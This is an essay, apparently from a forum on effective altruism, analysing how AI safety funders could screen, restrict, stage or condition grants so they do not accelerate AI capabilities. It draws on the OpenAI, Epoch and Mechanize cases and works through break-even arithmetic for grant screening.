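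Coefficient Giving considered the same danger when it later sought proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, acknowledges that such work might produce useful training data or give developers a score to optimize. One reason it gives for going ahead is the fairly modest budget of about $8–10 million. This is a weak reason, because a smaller budget reduces the good as well as the harm. The funder also tried to define the call so that it wouldn't reward agentic or deceptive abilities, which is a better safeguard.

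Coefficient Giving could make grants of $200 million or more through *Project Tailwind*, its September 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations. Founders have to explain how their work would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* doesn't mention having to explain how the work might speed up AI. Staff may ask about this when they meet applicants, but a written question would make it harder to forget.

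The Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 small grants before closing in 2026, let its managers record expected harm by scoring applications from −5 to +5. It funded those whose average score passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. At that threshold, one worried manager could block a project that two others strongly favored, because scores of 5, 5 and −2 average 2.67. However, not every application had several scores.

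EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will mostly make grants below $150,000 and publish quarterly reports on its choices. It expects most grants to "yield no or modest returns" while a few great successes make up for the rest. Critics would point out that this description doesn't account for grants that do harm.

### When a screen is worth its cost

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which five are harmful. Its screen catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20% of the other 95. If the funder rejects every flagged proposal, it stops three harmful projects and loses 19 good ones. This is worthwhile only if an average harmful project does more than about 6.3 times as much harm as an average good project does good.

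The answer changes a lot with the share of proposals that are harmful:

| Harmful proposals in 100 | Harmful ones stopped | Good ones rejected | Harm needed to justify the screen, in good projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 19.8 | 33 |
| 5 | 3 | 19 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 |

Funders should screen grants most carefully where harm is most common. Grants to AI labs and benchmark developers probably deserve more suspicion than grants to people who write about AI law.

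These figures assume that the money saved by rejecting projects does no good. If the funder can spend it on 22 other projects that are each 80% as good, it gets back the value of 17.6 good projects. The screen is then worthwhile even if a harmful project does only half as much harm as a good one does good. But replacements may be hard to find. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff had been surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund.

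Screening loses more good under hits-based giving, because the best proposals may look strange and so be the most likely to be flagged. If one project accounts for half of all the good, and the screen has a 40% chance of rejecting it, the break-even figure rises from 6.3 to 9.5.

The screen is better used to decide which proposals need a closer review. If that review clears 15 of the 19 good projects and one of the three harmful ones, the funder stops two harmful projects and loses four good ones, and the break-even figure falls to 2. At a week per proposal, the review would take one person 22 weeks, which is a lot of time in a field with few grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for $17–33 million on average.

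Any sensible screen would have flagged the OpenAI grant, since Open Philanthropy knew that the lab mostly did capabilities research. Staff might still have approved it for the board seat, but they would have had to compare the seat's value with an estimate of the harm. The screen would also have flagged Epoch's 2025 grant because of the FrontierMath dispute. Reviewers might well have cleared that grant after a second look, because nobody could show that the benchmark had sped up AI development.

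### Checking what leaders and staff believe

A funder can interview an organisation's leaders, read what they have published and ask former colleagues about them. These checks take little effort, but leaders' beliefs are a poor predictor of what they later do. Open Philanthropy checked OpenAI's leaders in 2017 and found their values closely aligned with its own.

One forum reader found a January 2025 post in which Sevilla, Epoch's director, called slowing down AI development a mistake. Open Philanthropy made its last known grant to Epoch the following month. A funder that treated the post as disqualifying would have rejected Epoch because of a director who stayed, and might still have failed to identify the colleagues who were about to leave.

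Hiring only people who share the funder's fears makes another Mechanize less likely, but it can badly distort a forecast. If six of ten forecasters expect human-level AI in 10 years and the other four expect it in 35, their average is 20 years. If a test of values keeps out three of those four, the average falls to about 14, a change of six years without any new evidence about AI. Readers who know how the organisation hires then have good reason to ignore the forecast.

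Leong said somebody diligent, honest, wise and responsible might deserve a job even if their views were the opposite of his. Another reader thought a strong attraction to money was a better warning sign than any philosophical position.

Leong also endorsed a comparison with journalists, who may disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from the people they cover. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because journalists of every party can see that a bribe is corrupt, but a forecaster who thinks faster AI will save lives sees nothing corrupt about starting an AI company.

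Funders would lose less by asking applicants about their conduct than about their beliefs. They could ask which labs pay the organisation, whether its staff own shares in AI companies, and whether any staff plan to start one. If Mechanize's founders were already making plans in February 2025, an honest answer to the last question would have revealed those plans. These questions work for both optimists and pessimists, but only if applicants answer truthfully.

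### Restricting money to a project

A restricted grant pays for a specific piece of work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered about $40 million, including grants for single projects lasting six months to two years. It also offered general support to existing research nonprofits and set a higher bar for new organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, also funds research projects.

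Restricting a grant to safety work increases a lab's total safety spending only if the grant is larger than what the lab would have spent on safety anyway. If OpenAI had planned to spend $12 million of its own money on safety over three years, a $30 million safety grant could have freed that $12 million for capabilities, but the other $18 million would have paid for extra safety work. So a restriction might have helped at OpenAI, especially early on, though some of the extra work might have been research like RLHF. The restriction would also have removed the reason for giving Karnofsky broad influence over the lab.

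Open Philanthropy could have funded Epoch's forecasts but not its benchmarks. OpenAI was already paying for FrontierMath, so this restriction would mainly have added paperwork. Restrictions work better on a grant for a professor's benchmark, because the funder can check whether the benchmark exists and is any good.

Under US law, a private foundation that gives money to a company, or to most other organisations that aren't public charities, must investigate the recipient, limit the money to charitable purposes, collect reports and require repayment of anything misspent. A foundation that neglects this can owe a tax of 20% of the grant. The law didn't require these steps for OpenAI in 2017, because OpenAI was a public charity, but a funder may ask for similar terms in any contract.

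Charity law wouldn't have protected against a faster AI race, because charitable purposes include scientific research for the public benefit, and that research can make AI more capable. Coefficient Giving expects any company it funds through Project Tailwind to be a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are also public-benefit corporations, so the legal form doesn't keep a company out of the race.

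### Paying in stages

A funder that pays in instalments can withhold the rest of the money when something goes wrong. Project Tailwind has three tiers: up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to launch an organisation, and larger sums to expand one. Founders whose work is going well can apply for the next tier after as little as three months.

Paying grants in stages is a good way to stop funding failures, but a project that makes AI more capable may look like a success and advance quickly to the next stage. To limit harm, the funder has to name the warning signs before the first payment. For OpenAI, one sign could have been a decision to take money from investors.

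A clause that let Open Philanthropy withhold payments once OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, in March 2019, would have covered at most the last $10 million of the grant. If Open Philanthropy was the unnamed donor that paid $20 million in 2018, nothing was left to withhold. A clause that applied as soon as OpenAI's leaders proposed the change, in the summer of 2017, would have covered up to $20 million while the lab was short of cash. It might have delayed the change or led OpenAI to look for investors sooner.

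The second year of Epoch's 2025 grant was worth about $2 million. Withholding that money after Mechanize's launch would have punished the people who stayed at Epoch. Short grants also make it harder to hire, since few people will leave a secure job for one that may end in six months. They also give a dominant funder even more power over small organisations.

### Controlling publication and access to benchmarks

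Some funders push grantees towards openness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn, requires grantees by default to release their work under open licences, with exceptions where openness would defeat the work's purpose, such as for devices that reveal tampering. It may demand stricter open-source commitments from companies in some countries to satisfy US charity rules. Openness helps show that a company's work benefits the public, but it also lets any lab use the results.

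A benchmark's owner can keep part of it secret. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a 2025 call for better tests of AI, requires private test questions so that models can't do well by having seen the answers in training. This makes scores more accurate, but it doesn't stop developers from trying to raise their scores on the benchmark. The call also gives preference to tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, over tests of general skill. That should make the tests less useful for ordinary product development, although one of the abilities listed is AI research itself, which labs have a strong reason to improve.

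The same call praises FrontierMath as a challenging benchmark and mentions in a footnote that OpenAI had access to it. Conditions on Epoch's earlier grants could have required it to disclose any contract with a lab and to keep most of the problems from the labs. Disclosure would have kept the mathematicians from being unpleasantly surprised by OpenAI's involvement, but Epoch might have lost the contract if it had refused access. Neither condition would have prevented the founding of Mechanize.

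In theory, a publication clause could have done more at OpenAI by requiring the lab to wait before publishing work that rivals could copy. But OpenAI became more secretive without one, and its secrecy didn't stop it from racing.

### Taking a board seat

A board seat gives a funder information and a vote, but it also takes up a senior person's time and lends the funder's name to the organisation. Open Philanthropy did not have a secure hold on its OpenAI seat and lost it when Karnofsky resigned.

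A stronger version would have been a right, written into OpenAI's bylaws, for Open Philanthropy to approve any plan to take investors or change who controlled the lab. The right would have belonged to Open Philanthropy rather than to Karnofsky, so it could have survived his departure, and it would probably have given the funder real bargaining power in 2019. But OpenAI might have refused to give a veto to a donor that supplied less than a quarter of its donations, and a veto can also block a change that would make the lab safer. At Epoch, a board seat might have let the funder learn of the OpenAI contract sooner, but a director can't stop employees from leaving.

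### Refunds and waiting periods

A grant agreement can require a recipient to return unspent money if its purpose changes. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund voluntarily did something similar. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that when they decided to step back, they closed the fund rather than hand it to a new team because they believed donors had trusted them to use the money for its original purpose.

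A refund clause wouldn't have slowed OpenAI much. If OpenAI had been required to repay the full $30 million when it took outside investment, Khosla's $50 million alone would have covered it. Open Philanthropy would have had more to spend on safety, but OpenAI would have kept everything it had learned. Such a clause is most useful with a small organisation that abandons its mission while it still has most of the grant. Epoch hadn't done that, and a refund triggered by staff leaving would have taken money from the colleagues who stayed.

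California law makes it almost impossible to impose a waiting period on departing staff, such as a year in which former forecasters may not found an AI company. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from working in a lawful profession or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024 the state has also refused to recognise such contracts signed elsewhere. A funder can't easily get round this by having the grantee impose the waiting period, because it would still restrain the employee.

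Courts in England and many US states may enforce a short, narrow ban that protects an employer's secrets or customers, but a funder's wish for slower AI is not one of those interests. Even an enforceable ban might have delayed Mechanize by a year at most.

Employers in California can still protect trade secrets, keep ownership of unpublished data and software, and forbid staff to work on a rival business during their paid hours. These rules would stop a departing employee from taking a private benchmark, but not from using the skills gained by building it. Mechanize's founders said they didn't plan to make meaningful use of their old employer's tools, so even strict enforcement would probably have changed little about their company.
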